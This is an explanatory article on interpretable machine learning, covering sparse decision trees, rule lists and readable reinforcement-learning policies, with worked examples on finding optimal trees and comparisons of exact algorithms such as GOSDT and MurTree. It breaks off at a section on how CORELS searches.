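# Interpretability of sparse decision trees, rule lists and reinforcement-learning policies

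## What are sparse trees, rule lists and policies, and what makes one interpretable?

A decision tree is a predictive model in the form of a flowchart. The user starts at the top, answers a question about the case, and follows the matching branch to the next question, continuing until they reach a leaf, which contains the prediction. A rule list, or decision list, is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction. Trees and lists are sparse when they have few leaves or rules, so a person can read the whole model and apply it with pencil and paper. Morgan and Sonquist published the first algorithm for growing a tree from data in 1963. In the 1970s, the builders of expert systems wrote the same kind of logical rules by hand.

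Readable rules can also govern a series of actions. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most numerical reward over time. It learns a policy, a rule that maps the agent's current state to the action it takes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, usually too large for anyone to follow. An interpretable policy is one that a person can read as they would a small tree.

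*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), lists ten grand challenges for the field. The first concerns sparse logical models, such as trees and rule lists, and the last concerns interpretable reinforcement learning. The survey lists three open questions under each.

### One model in three forms

A real rule list can be very short. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that an algorithm called CORELS found in criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release:

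1. If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Else if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Else if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Else predict no arrest.

For a man of 22 with two priors, the first rule fails, the second applies, and the user stops there.

All three rules before the final "else" predict arrest, so their order makes no difference. The user can simply predict arrest whenever at least one of the three conditions holds. This unordered version is a decision set, called a formula in disjunctive normal form in logic (an "or" of several "ands").

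The equivalent tree starts with the question "more than three priors?", and "yes" leads to a leaf marked "arrest". "No" leads to "aged 18–20?". For people in that age range, the next question is "male?", where "yes" leads to "arrest" and "no" to "no arrest". For everyone else, the next question is "aged 21–23?", followed by "two or three priors?" for those who are. The tree has five questions and six leaves, and it agrees with the rule list on every possible person. Each path from the top to a leaf is a rule, so writing out all six paths gives a rule list, and keeping only the three that end in "arrest" gives a decision set. If a single question may combine several conditions, a rule list is itself a lopsided tree in which every "yes" leads straight to a leaf.

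Order starts to matter once the rules give different answers. Suppose we add the rule "if over 60, predict no arrest" at the top. The list grows by one line, but in the decision set, the rule about more than three priors now needs the extra condition "and aged 60 or under" (the other two rules already exclude older people). A dozen such exceptions would add many more conditions. This reflects a theoretical result in *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* (2019), which describes decision lists, invented by Rivest, as a strict generalisation of formulas in disjunctive normal form.

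The size of the Broward County model depends on what is counted, which affects whether a tree, list or set looks better. Rudin counts three rules, and the tree has six leaves. The definitions in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) count every condition, plus one for each rule in a list or one for the default in a set, which gives the list a size of nine and the set a size of six. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compared sets and lists by the size of the model and the size of the explanation for a single case. Sets did better among models that fit the training data perfectly, while lists did better among sparse models that trade some accuracy for size.

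### What "best" means for a small model

A larger tree can always match the training data at least as well as a smaller one, so a search for the fewest errors alone will favour large trees. The usual remedy is to charge for size. Rudin's version, the regularised objective, is

objective(*f*) = (misclassified training points ÷ *n*) + λ × size(*f*)

where *f* is the model, *n* is the number of training points, and size means the number of leaves or rules. Lower is better. The penalty λ (lambda) is the amount of training accuracy that the user would give up to make the model one leaf smaller. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the training points to earn its place.

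Suppose there are 1,000 training points and two candidate trees, one with six leaves and 300 errors, the other with ten leaves and 270 errors. At λ = 0.01 their objectives are 0.36 and 0.37, so the smaller tree is preferred. At λ = 0.005 they are 0.33 and 0.32, so the larger tree is preferred. The objectives are equal at λ = 0.0075, because the four extra leaves improve accuracy by three percentage points in total. The data don't determine λ, so the user has to choose it, either by judging how much an extra leaf should improve accuracy to justify including it or by trying several values on held-out data.

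An optimal tree comes with a proof that no other tree within the stated limits has a lower objective. The standard algorithms, CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993), offer no such proof. They are greedy methods, which pick the question that looks best at each step and never go back to replace it. Rudin and colleagues point out that when a greedy tree predicts badly, nobody can tell whether a tree of that size was the wrong kind of model for the problem or whether the algorithm missed a good one.

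### Policies, states and rewards

Rudin and colleagues illustrate reinforcement learning with a system that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The state is the patient's current information, such as glucose readings, diet, exercise and weight. The actions are amounts of insulin. The reward is positive when blood sugar is in the healthy range and negative when it is outside. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Together these parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it as *M* = (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, γ), for states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor. The agent starts without *T* or *R* and has to learn from experience.

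The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number above 0 and at most 1 that sets how much later rewards count. For rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂, …, the return is *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Suppose each reading in the healthy range earns +1 and each reading outside it earns −1. A large dose brings the next reading into range but makes the two after that too low, while a moderate dose leaves the next reading too high but brings the following two into range. With γ = 0.9, the large dose returns 1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −0.71 and the moderate dose returns +0.71. With γ = 0.5, the large dose has the higher return, +0.25 against −0.25. To judge whether a dose is sensible, a reader therefore needs to know what usually happens afterwards and how much weight the designers gave it.

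A tree policy is a decision tree with actions in its leaves. The survey's example is a tree that Silva and colleagues learned in 2020 for Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed. Silva and colleagues' plot of the policy against the two pole measurements shows that it treats left and right differently. This may be harmless, since many reasonable policies for the task are lopsided, but it would have been hard to spot in a table of network weights.

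Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that interpretable reinforcement learning needs readable inputs and readable models of transitions and rewards, as well as readable decisions. Researchers have worked on each part. For example, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Bewley and Lécué that represents the reward function as a binary tree, with tests on the state and action at the inner nodes and rewards at the leaves.

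### What makes a model interpretable

Rudin and colleagues give a deliberately loose definition, in which an interpretable model obeys domain-specific constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Mathematically, the modeller minimises the average loss plus a penalty for being difficult to interpret, and may also impose hard limits on the model. The regularised objective is the special case where the penalty is the number of leaves. In another domain, the constraint might be a law of physics, or a requirement that predicted risk never falls as some measurement rises.

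Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and asked that every such claim fix a specific definition. The 2021 definition partly meets this request, because somebody has to write the constraints down, but it is too loose to guarantee that the constraints help a reader. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a solution to the optimisation problem may still not be interpretable enough to use, and they expect modellers to revise the constraints over several rounds with domain experts. They also do not promise that people will trust a readable model, since readers may examine it and correctly decide not to.

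They want interpretable models used wherever possible in high-stakes decisions and hold that this need not reduce accuracy, though that claim is still disputed. They think interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising, or for outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan that a doctor will check anyway.

They oppose the alternative, post-hoc explanation, which is an approximate account of a black box made after training. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, is a black box because it is secret. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could probably understand it if the company published it.

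Her main argument against post-hoc explanations is short. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, the user could throw the black box away and keep the explanation. So a useful stand-in for a truly complicated model must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Agreement on predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. (She does not clear COMPAS of bias. How far it depends on race remains unclear.)

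Lipton is more forgiving of post-hoc explanations. He observes that people also explain their own decisions after the fact, and that a post-hoc method doesn't change the model's predictive performance. But he warns that a method tuned to please its audience can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, also distinguish transparent models from post-hoc explanations, and see explanations as most important where a transparent model is infeasible. That seems right. A small tree has no gap between explanation and computation, because the path a case takes through the tree is the computation.

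Distillation, a popular technique in reinforcement learning, trains a simpler model, often a tree, to imitate a trained neural network. If the tree then replaces the network and chooses the actions, it is an interpretable policy, because the reader can inspect the model that acts. If the network still chooses the actions and the tree only describes it, the same tree is a post-hoc explanation, and all of Rudin's objections apply.

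### Why sparsity stands in for interpretability

Lipton's strictest notion of a transparent model is simulatability, which means that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step from input to prediction in reasonable time. For trees, he distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for a single prediction. A tree with ten questions on every path can have 1,024 leaves, so anyone can work out one prediction in a minute, but hardly anyone can hold the whole tree in mind. He concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps trees simulatable by limiting the depth of ordinary ones and by testing GOSDT, an algorithm that finds provably minimal trees.

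Rudin gives an example of a large model whose individual predictions can still be easy to explain. A lender's decision set might contain hundreds of grounds for refusing a loan, but a rejected applicant needs to see only one that applies, such as "at least four bad past trades". Approvals are harder to explain, because the lender would have to go through every ground and show that it doesn't apply.

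Sparsity is an attractive stand-in for interpretability because a computer can count a tree's leaves but cannot measure how well people understand it. Rudin and colleagues also give reasons to think that sparser models are easier for people to understand and use. They cite Miller's 1956 finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. A short model makes it easier to ask how the output would change if one input changed, and a doctor can memorise it. It also leaves less room for clerical error. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of forms will contain a mistake. With five inputs, the share would be about one in twenty.

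Sparsity does not always make a model interpretable. A classifier that judged photographs by three pixels would be extremely sparse, but nobody would call it interpretable. People may also reject a loan model that ignores most of an applicant's credit history, even if the model is short. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work by Elomaa and by Freitas on readers' resistance to oversimplified accounts of complex matters. A short model can also rest on obscure inputs. Lipton uses "decomposability" to mean that each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself, and a three-leaf tree over heavily engineered features does not meet this requirement. Testing whether people follow sparse models better in practice requires experiments with human readers.

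### Six open questions from 2021

The first problem Rudin and colleagues raise for trees and lists is scale. The best exact methods of the time could handle thousands of samples and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes, and their running time often grew exponentially with the number of features. Rudin and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could find optimal trees on large datasets as fast as CART finds ordinary ones.

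Many of these methods accept only yes-or-no inputs, so the analyst first has to turn a numerical feature such as age into "over 50", "over 51" and so on, a step called binarisation. Placing a threshold between every pair of neighbouring values preserves the best tree, but turns a measurement with 1,000 distinct values into 999 features. Using only a few thresholds keeps the search small but may rule out the best tree. Can an algorithm efficiently choose the feature, the threshold and the shape of the tree together?

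A domain may also impose its own constraints. For example, a hospital may want the most urgent patients to be classified with the fewest questions. A greedy method chooses one question at a time, so it cannot easily enforce a condition on the whole tree. An exact method can, but the condition may make the search harder even though fewer trees satisfy it. How algorithms can handle such constraints better is an open question.

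For reinforcement learning, Rudin and colleagues ask in their survey which constraints would produce a policy that is both accurate and readable. Trees built on statements such as "block 1 is on block 2" are easy to read, but someone has to supply the statements, and a camera provides only pixels. Rudin and colleagues would also like explanations to capture the longer-term consequences of an action, which a leaf labeled "push left" does not show.

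It is also unclear when such a policy exists. In 2018 Verma and colleagues wrote policies as short programs in a readable language, and the programs performed slightly worse than the neural networks they imitated. The imitation may have been at fault, or there may have been no short program that did as well. Rudin and colleagues would like a simple way to check whether the search is worthwhile before starting it. They already have a rough test for classifiers, based on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models of a given kind whose objective is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If very different algorithms score about equally on a dataset, that set is probably large, and a large set is more likely to contain a simple model. It is unclear what assumptions would let a modeller expect the same of policies.

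The remaining question is whether the state space can be simplified, or at least understood. In an encouraging medical example from the survey, Zhang and colleagues computed a treatment policy only at the points where clinicians treat patients differently, instead of at every time step. This made the state space much smaller and planning faster. But the method relied on records of what clinicians had done, and a robot learning from raw images in an unfamiliar house has no such records.

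## Why is the best small tree hard to find, and how do exact methods find it?

The best small tree is hard to find because there are far too many candidates to score them all. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) counted the possible trees on 20 yes-or-no features. There are 8,000 trees with a depth of at most two, meaning at most two questions on any path. There are about 941 million with a depth of at most three, and about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ with a depth of at most four. A computer scoring a billion trees a second would need about 265 years to score all the trees with a depth of at most four.

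The numbers grow this fast because each branch of the root leads to a smaller tree, and any tree on the left can go with any tree on the right. Write *T*(*d*, *p*) for the number of trees of depth at most *d* on *p* features, counting a single leaf as a tree. Then *T*(0, *p*) = 1 and

*T*(*d*, *p*) = 1 + *p* × *T*(*d* − 1, *p* − 1)²

The 1 stands for stopping at a leaf, *p* for the choice of first question, and the square for the two branches. The number of features falls by one at each level because there is no point in asking the same question twice on one path. Because of the square, every extra level roughly doubles the number of digits. (Hu and colleagues leave out the single leaf, which is why they get 8,000 and not 8,001.)

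### How hard the problem is in general

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal decision tree is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every input for any NP-complete problem, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A fast algorithm for one of these problems would yield fast algorithms for all the others, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof is stronger evidence that the problem is hard than the huge number of candidate trees, since a computer can sort twenty names alphabetically in an instant even though they have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

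Hyafil and Rivest's theorem is about trees that classify every case correctly and use the fewest tests on average. In *MurTree*, Demirović, Lukina and colleagues (2020) point out that the proof adapts easily to the more common goal of making the fewest errors within a depth limit.

The problem remains hard even if we accept a tree somewhat larger than necessary. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) proves that for any constant *C*, it is NP-hard to find an accurate tree at most *C* times the size of the smallest one. So under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of 100 of the smallest size on every problem. Under a stronger but still widely accepted assumption, the unavoidable factor grows with the size of the tree. The theorem holds even when the learner can get the correct answer for any input it chooses, which is more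 help than a real dataset gives.

Earlier theorems about learning from examples left open whether finding a small tree becomes easy if the learner may get a fixed share of cases wrong, such as 1%. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) shows that the problem is still hard for some fixed error rate. The same proof shows that it is NP-hard to take a correct but large tree and find the smallest equivalent one, even if the small tree only has to agree with the large one on a short list of inputs.

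Another approach is to build a tree quickly and then repair it. Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2025), in *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search*, studied repairs that make a fixed number of changes of one type, such as changing a question's threshold, or changing both its threshold and its feature. Finding the repair that removes the most errors is NP-complete in general.

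These theorems describe the worst case, and a hospital's dataset may be much easier. Parameterised complexity studies which properties of the input make a problem hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in a quantity *k* if the exponential part of the running time depends only on *k*. A running time of 2^*k* × *n* meets this definition, but *n*^*k* does not. With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, the first is about a million steps and the second is 10³⁰.

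According to the review of earlier work in *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025), finding the smallest tree is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of features and the size of the tree combined. It is very probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of features alone. *The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees* (2022) traces the effect of extra features to the number of leaves that predict the class with fewer leaves.

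This helps with sparse trees, which are small by design, but a "tractable" problem can still take too long to solve in practice. For the repair problem, Harviainen and colleagues found that having few features, or few possible values per feature, does not help by itself. When both are small, they can solve it in time proportional to (*D* + 1)^(2*d*) multiplied by a fixed power of the input's size, where *D* is the number of values and *d* the number of features. Yes-or-no features have two values, so the first factor is 9^*d*, which is 59,049 for five features and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ for twenty. Practical algorithms need to run far faster than their worst-case guarantees, and they do so by discarding most of the search as they go.

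### Where greedy splitting goes wrong

Greedy methods such as CART avoid the search by choosing one question at a time. An invented dataset shows how this can fail. It has 80 points and three yes-or-no features, written as 1 and 0. The label *y* is 1 when exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 1 (exclusive or, XOR). The third feature, *x*₃, matches the label for 15 of every 20 points.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *y* | Points with *x*₃ = 0 | Points with *x*₃ = 1 |
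|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

Let λ be 0.02 and let the tree have at most two splits on any path. With no splits, the tree misclassifies 40 of the 80 points, and its regularised objective is 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52. Splitting first on *x*₁ or *x*₂ doesn't reduce the errors, because half the points on each side still have *y* = 1. Splitting on *x*₃ cuts the errors to 20, for an objective of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, so a greedy method picks *x*₃.

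The greedy method then stops at an objective of 0.29, because no further single split lowers it. Among the 40 points with *x*₃ = 1, 30 have *y* = 1 and 10 have *y* = 0. Splitting them on *x*₁ gives two groups of 20, each with 15 points where *y* = 1 and 5 where *y* = 0. The tree still makes 10 errors on these points, and the extra leaf raises the objective. The same happens among the points with *x*₃ = 0. Yet a tree that splits on *x*₁ and then on *x*₂ in both branches makes no errors with four leaves, for an objective of 0.08.

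Neither question in the better tree is useful without the other, so a method that looks one question ahead cannot detect their joint value. Allowing a third level would not fully correct the mistake. With *x*₃ at the top, a perfect tree has to test *x*₁ and *x*₂ separately under each branch, which takes eight leaves and gives an objective value of 0.16. Hu and colleagues describe the same problem in practice: a greedy algorithm can use many extra splits to compensate for a bad one near the top.

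Rudin and colleagues give an example of this on Monk 2, a standard test dataset. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that correctly classified 75.74% of the training data and 69.44% of the test data. GOSDT produced a tree with 9 leaves that correctly classified 81.07% and 73.15%. GOSDT's tree is both smaller and more accurate on the training data, so it has the lower objective whatever value of λ is used to trade size against accuracy.

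Monk 2 is one dataset, chosen to illustrate the point. Hu and colleagues compared CART with exact search on seven datasets and found that existing methods were often close to optimal and sometimes optimal.

### Dividing the search into subproblems

Exact search depends on being able to optimize a tree's two branches separately. The first question splits the points into two groups, and choices made in one branch don't affect the errors in the other. So the best tree with a given first question consists of that question followed by the best tree for each group.

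To turn this into a calculation, let *S* be the group of points that reach some place in the tree, *d* the number of further questions allowed on a path, and *n* the number of points in the whole dataset. A leaf predicts the majority class, so it costs

leaf(*S*) = (points of *S* in the minority class ÷ *n*) + λ

and the best subtree for the group costs

best(*S*, *d*) = the smaller of leaf(*S*) and the minimum over all features *j* of [best(*S* with *j* = 0, *d* − 1) + best(*S* with *j* = 1, *d* − 1)]

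with best(*S*, 0) = leaf(*S*). Both terms of leaf(*S*) are shares of the whole dataset. If errors were a share of the group instead, the costs of the two branches would not add up to the cost of the tree.

This is dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and combines the results. Demirović and colleagues trace its use for decision trees back to the 1970s. The number of trees grows so quickly because every left branch can be paired with every right branch. The recursion avoids forming those pairs by finding the best left branch and the best right branch separately, then adding their scores. Even without further optimizations, with 20 features and a depth of four, it works through about 1.9 million subproblems instead of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees.

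Many of those subproblems are duplicates. The same answers to "over 50?" and "smoker?" select the same people whichever question comes first, and a set of four answers can come in 24 orders. With caching, an algorithm stores each result and looks it up when the subproblem recurs, so it has to solve at most 87,441 subproblems in this example.

That is trivial for a modern computer, but 20 features is not many, especially after binarisation. With 1,000 features, the same count exceeds 600 billion. For a fixed depth, the work grows as a power of the number of features, with the depth as the exponent. This is why the problem can be NP-complete in general and still be manageable for shallow trees.

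### Upper bounds, lower bounds and pruning

Branch and bound removes most of the remaining work. For each subproblem, the algorithm keeps an upper bound (the cost of a solution it already has) and a lower bound (a cost that no solution can beat). If the lower bound for a group of candidates is no lower than the cost of the best complete tree so far, the algorithm can discard, or prune, the whole group without evaluating each candidate.

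*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GOSDT, starts every subproblem with two easy bounds. The upper bound is the objective value of making the group a single leaf. The lower bound is the share of unavoidable errors plus λ for one leaf. For example, if two patients have identical records and only one relapsed, every tree gives both the same prediction and gets one wrong.

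In the XOR example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ fully determine the label, so there are no unavoidable errors and the lower bound for any group is only 0.02. For a group containing both classes, the bound can be raised to 0.04. Splitting the group produces at least two leaves, which add at least 0.04 to the objective. Leaving it as a leaf adds at least 5/80 + 0.02 = 0.0825, because every mixed group in this dataset has at least five points in its minority class.

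The whole search now takes a few lines. Suppose the algorithm tries the features in order.

1. It starts with the single leaf, at a cost of 0.52.
2. It puts *x*₁ at the root. The group with *x*₁ = 0 has 20 points of each class and would cost 0.27 as a leaf. Splitting it on *x*₂ separates the classes completely, for a cost of 0.04. This equals the lower bound, so there is no need to try *x*₃.
3. The group with *x*₁ = 1 also costs 0.04 after a split on *x*₂. The total is 0.08, which becomes the best so far.
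4. It considers *x*₂ at the root. Both groups are mixed, so they cost at least 0.04 each and 0.08 together. No tree here can improve on the best so far, and the algorithm moves on.
5. It considers *x*₃ at the root. Each group has 30 points of one class and 10 of the other, so again each costs at least 0.04, and the algorithm discards this root as well.

Nothing remains to search, so 0.08 is the lowest objective possible. The algorithm never computed the objective of the best tree under *x*₃ (it is 0.29, for the tree that the greedy method chose). It only had to establish that this objective could not be below 0.08.

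The last two steps depend on discarding candidates whose lower bound only equals the best objective, as Hu and colleagues' algorithm does. The drawback is that the search misses ties. The tree that splits on *x*₂ first is as good as the one that splits on *x*₁ first, but the user will see only one of them.

If the algorithm had started with *x*₃, it would have recorded 0.29 as its first decent result and found the better tree later. A bad start slows the search but does not change the objective of the final tree. Hu and colleagues therefore start their search with the objective of CART's tree, so their result is never worse than CART's, even if the user stops the search early.

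The penalty λ also gives bounds that apply before any searching. Since a tree with *H* leaves has an objective of at least λ*H*, an optimal tree can have no more leaves than the best objective so far divided by λ. If that objective is 0.29 and λ = 0.02, the limit is 14 leaves. Hu and colleagues prove that in an optimal tree, each leaf must correctly classify at least a fraction λ of all the data, and at least a fraction 2λ must reach each question. With 10,000 points and λ = 0.01, an algorithm can therefore ignore any question that fewer than 200 points would reach.

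The most effective bounds were the one for unavoidable errors and the lookahead bound, which discards a partly grown tree if its lower bound plus the penalty for one more leaf already reaches the best objective found so far. These cut the time needed to find the optimum by a factor of at least 100. Most of the bounds get stronger as λ rises, so a user who is content with a very small tree usually gets a proof of optimality sooner.

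### A shortcut for the last two levels

Most subproblems in a search are near the bottom of the tree, so speeding up the last two levels speeds up nearly the whole search. MurTree, an algorithm by Demirović and colleagues, stops recursing when two levels remain and switches to a method based on counting.

The algorithm first goes through the data once and counts, for each class, the points that have each feature and each pair of features. It gets all the other counts by subtraction. In the XOR example, 20 points with *y* = 1 have *x*₁ = 1, and none of them also has *x*₂ = 1, so 20 − 0 = 20 have *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. For *y* = 0, the corresponding number is 20 − 20 = 0. A leaf for *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 therefore holds only points with *y* = 1 and makes no errors. The algorithm can score every possible leaf like this without going through the data again.

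It then finds the best second question for each side of each possible root. Because the two sides are independent, it only has to check pairs of features (a root and one child), not triples (a root and both children). It finds the tree on *x*₁ and *x*₂ directly from the table of counts.

With |*D*| points and |*F*| features, the ordinary recursion needs about |*D*| × |*F*|² steps for a depth-two tree. The counting method needs about |*D*| × *m*² + |*F*|², where *m* is the largest number of features that are "yes" for any one point. With 10,000 points, 200 features and an *m* of 20, the recursion needs 400 million steps and the counting method about 4 million. The counting method relies on *m* being small, but if most answers are "yes", the user can reverse all the questions. Demirović and colleagues considered a similar shortcut for three levels, but preliminary tests showed no practical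 benefit.

### Four exact algorithms

Four well-known exact algorithms appeared around 2020. All four store results and prune the search, but they differ in what they minimise and in how they match a new subproblem to one already solved.

| Algorithm | Objective | Limits set by the user | Key for stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSDT (Hu and colleagues) | errors plus λ per leaf | λ only | the set of leaves, in any order |
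| DL8.5 (Aglin, Nijssen and Schaus) | errors | depth | the answers on the path |
| GOSDT (Lin and colleagues) | errors plus λ per leaf, or another measure such as F-score | λ only | the points in the group |
| MurTree (Demirović and colleagues) | errors, with a penalty as an extension | depth and number of questions | the points in the group |

OSDT takes many of its bounds from CORELS, the rule-list algorithm that produced the Broward County model. OSDT represents a tree as a collection of leaves and grows the tree by splitting some leaves and leaving others unchanged.

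DL8.5 uses the recursion directly, with a depth limit in place of a penalty. Its main addition was an upper limit on the objective value of the second branch. Suppose, in the XOR example, that the best tree so far has an objective value of 0.29 and that the left side of a new candidate already contributes 0.04. The right side is only useful if it contributes less than 0.25, which rules out leaving it as a leaf at 0.27. (DL8.5 itself counts only errors, but the logic is the same.) If the algorithm finds no subtree below this limit, it stores the limit as a lower bound and can reuse it when the same subproblem comes up again.

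DL8.5 identifies a subproblem by the answers that lead to it, whereas GOSDT identifies it by the data points it contains. If everyone over 70 in a dataset is retired, the answers "over 70" and "over 70 and retired" describe the same people, and GOSDT solves for them once. GOSDT also keeps a queue of unsolved subproblems, so it can start one branch before finishing another. Whenever the bounds on a subproblem improve, it updates the larger problems that depend on it. It can then reject a question whose best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another, before it has solved either. If the user stops the search early, GOSDT reports how far its tree could be from the optimum.

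MurTree builds on DL8.5 and adds the depth-two method, a limit on the number of questions, and a lower bound based on similar groups. Suppose the best subtree for one group makes 30 errors, and a second group lacks eight of those points but has five new ones. Removing eight points can remove at most eight errors, and adding points can't remove any, so the best subtree for the second group must make at least 22 errors. MurTree also searches the branch that seems more likely to have many errors first, because if it does, there is often no need to search the other.

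Demirović and colleagues compared MurTree with DL8.5, giving each ten minutes per dataset on an ordinary laptop processor. Four of their datasets show the pattern, with times in seconds:

| Dataset | Points | Yes-or-no features | DL8.5, depth 4 | MurTree, depth 4 | DL8.5, depth 5 | MurTree, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-credit | 1,000 | 112 | 326 | 2 | over 600 | 86 |
| default_credit | 30,000 | 44 | 155 | 4 | over 600 | 68 |
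| letter | 20,000 | 224 | over 600 | 296 | over 600 | over 600 |
| australian | 690 | 1,163 | over 600 | 386 | over 600 | over 600 |

The comparison is fair because both algorithms solved the same problem, and any tree they finish has the same number of errors. The australian dataset has only 690 points, but at depth four it took almost a hundred times as long as default_credit, which has 30,000, because it has 1,163 features instead of 44. In a separate test, Demirović and colleagues made copies of the data, and MurTree's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. Adding a level of depth increased the running time much more.

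The comparison with GOSDT is harder to interpret. Demirović and colleagues ran it on 68 datasets with its default penalty of 0.01 and a ten-minute limit, and it ran out of time on 65% of them. MurTree found optimal trees of depth four or less within seconds or minutes, even with no penalty. But GOSDT had no depth limit, so it had to prove that its tree was optimal among trees of any depth. This difference may not matter much to users, since GOSDT's trees were no deeper than four on 90% of the datasets. The tests also come from MurTree's inventors, who left out the detailed tables for this comparison.

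MurTree also helps users who have not yet decided on λ. A single run with no penalty stores the best tree of every permitted size, so the user can immediately look up the optimal tree for any λ, within the limits on depth and number of questions.

### General-purpose solvers

An older approach is to describe the problem in a standard mathematical form and hand it to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, the problem is written as linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. One variable might be 1 if the root splits on age and 0 if it doesn't, while others record which leaf each training point reaches. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, so the root may split half on age and half on income. The solution is not a real tree, but its objective is a lower bound on the objective of the best real tree. The solver then forces the fractions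 to 0 or 1, one after another, and prunes the search as it goes.

Rudin and colleagues explain that the constraints are hard to choose because a short formulation lets the solver process each step quickly, while a longer one usually gives tighter lower bounds and needs fewer steps. As of 2021, they judged that solvers were less efficient than the best custom algorithms and that nobody knew how to formulate the problem to get the most out of one.

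SAT solvers check whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Narodytska and colleagues used one in 2018 to look for the smallest tree that classifies every training point correctly. No such tree exists if two points with identical features have different labels, which is common in real data, although later versions can allow errors. The formula also becomes very large, so they had to work with samples of 5–20% of each dataset. Demirović and colleagues report that MurTree found perfect trees for the same samples within seconds.

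Both kinds of solver scale poorly with the number of training points because each point adds variables. According to Demirović and colleagues, the running time may grow exponentially with the number of points, and studies of these methods typically use no more than about a thousand. General-purpose solvers also lack a built-in way to use the independence of a tree's two branches, the property that custom algorithms exploit most.

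Some formulations save time by fixing the shape of the tree in advance. BinOCT, a mixed-integer method by Verwer and Zhang, considers only complete trees, in which every path has the same length. Only one of the 429 possible shapes for a tree with eight leaves is complete. Hu and colleagues compared BinOCT with OSDT on tic-tac-toe data, using eight leaves for both. BinOCT's tree was 76.7% accurate and OSDT's was 82.9%. On the Monk 1 dataset, BinOCT reached 91.1% with two useless questions in its tree, and OSDT reached 100%.

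Solvers' one clear advantage is flexibility. A modeller who wants to limit the difference in error rates between two groups of people can often add a constraint and run the same solver again. In a custom algorithm, each bound needs a proof that it never discards the best tree, and that proof may fail when the objective changes. For example, MurTree's bound for similar groups of data does not work in its current form for trees that predict numbers. When Lin and colleagues extended OSDT's approach from accuracy to measures such as F-score, only two of its bounds carried over easily, and they had to derive replacements for the rest.

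## How is the best rule list found?

A tree search can work on the two branches under a question separately, but a rule list has only one branch to continue, because anyone who matches a rule leaves the list. There are far fewer lists than trees at any depth, which makes the search simpler. But the order of the rules makes it harder, because five rules can be arranged in 120 orders, and when their predictions differ, each order may be a different model.

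A single rule can also combine several conditions, such as "aged 18–20 and male". Most algorithms therefore build a pool of candidate rules before the search starts, a step called rule mining. The search then only has to choose rules from the pool and put them in order.

The resulting list can be optimal only among lists made from that pool. If the miner stops at two conditions per rule, the proof of optimality does not cover lists with three-condition rules. The analyst's categories also limit the possible lists, since a rule cannot split at age 19 if 18–20 is a single bracket.

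*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites a result by Rivest to argue that lists can be more compact than trees. Lists whose rules have at most *k* conditions can express everything that trees of depth *k* can, and more. But this comparison does not account for the number of rules. A tree with eight leaves may become an equally long list, so which form is shorter depends on the data.

### How CORELS searches

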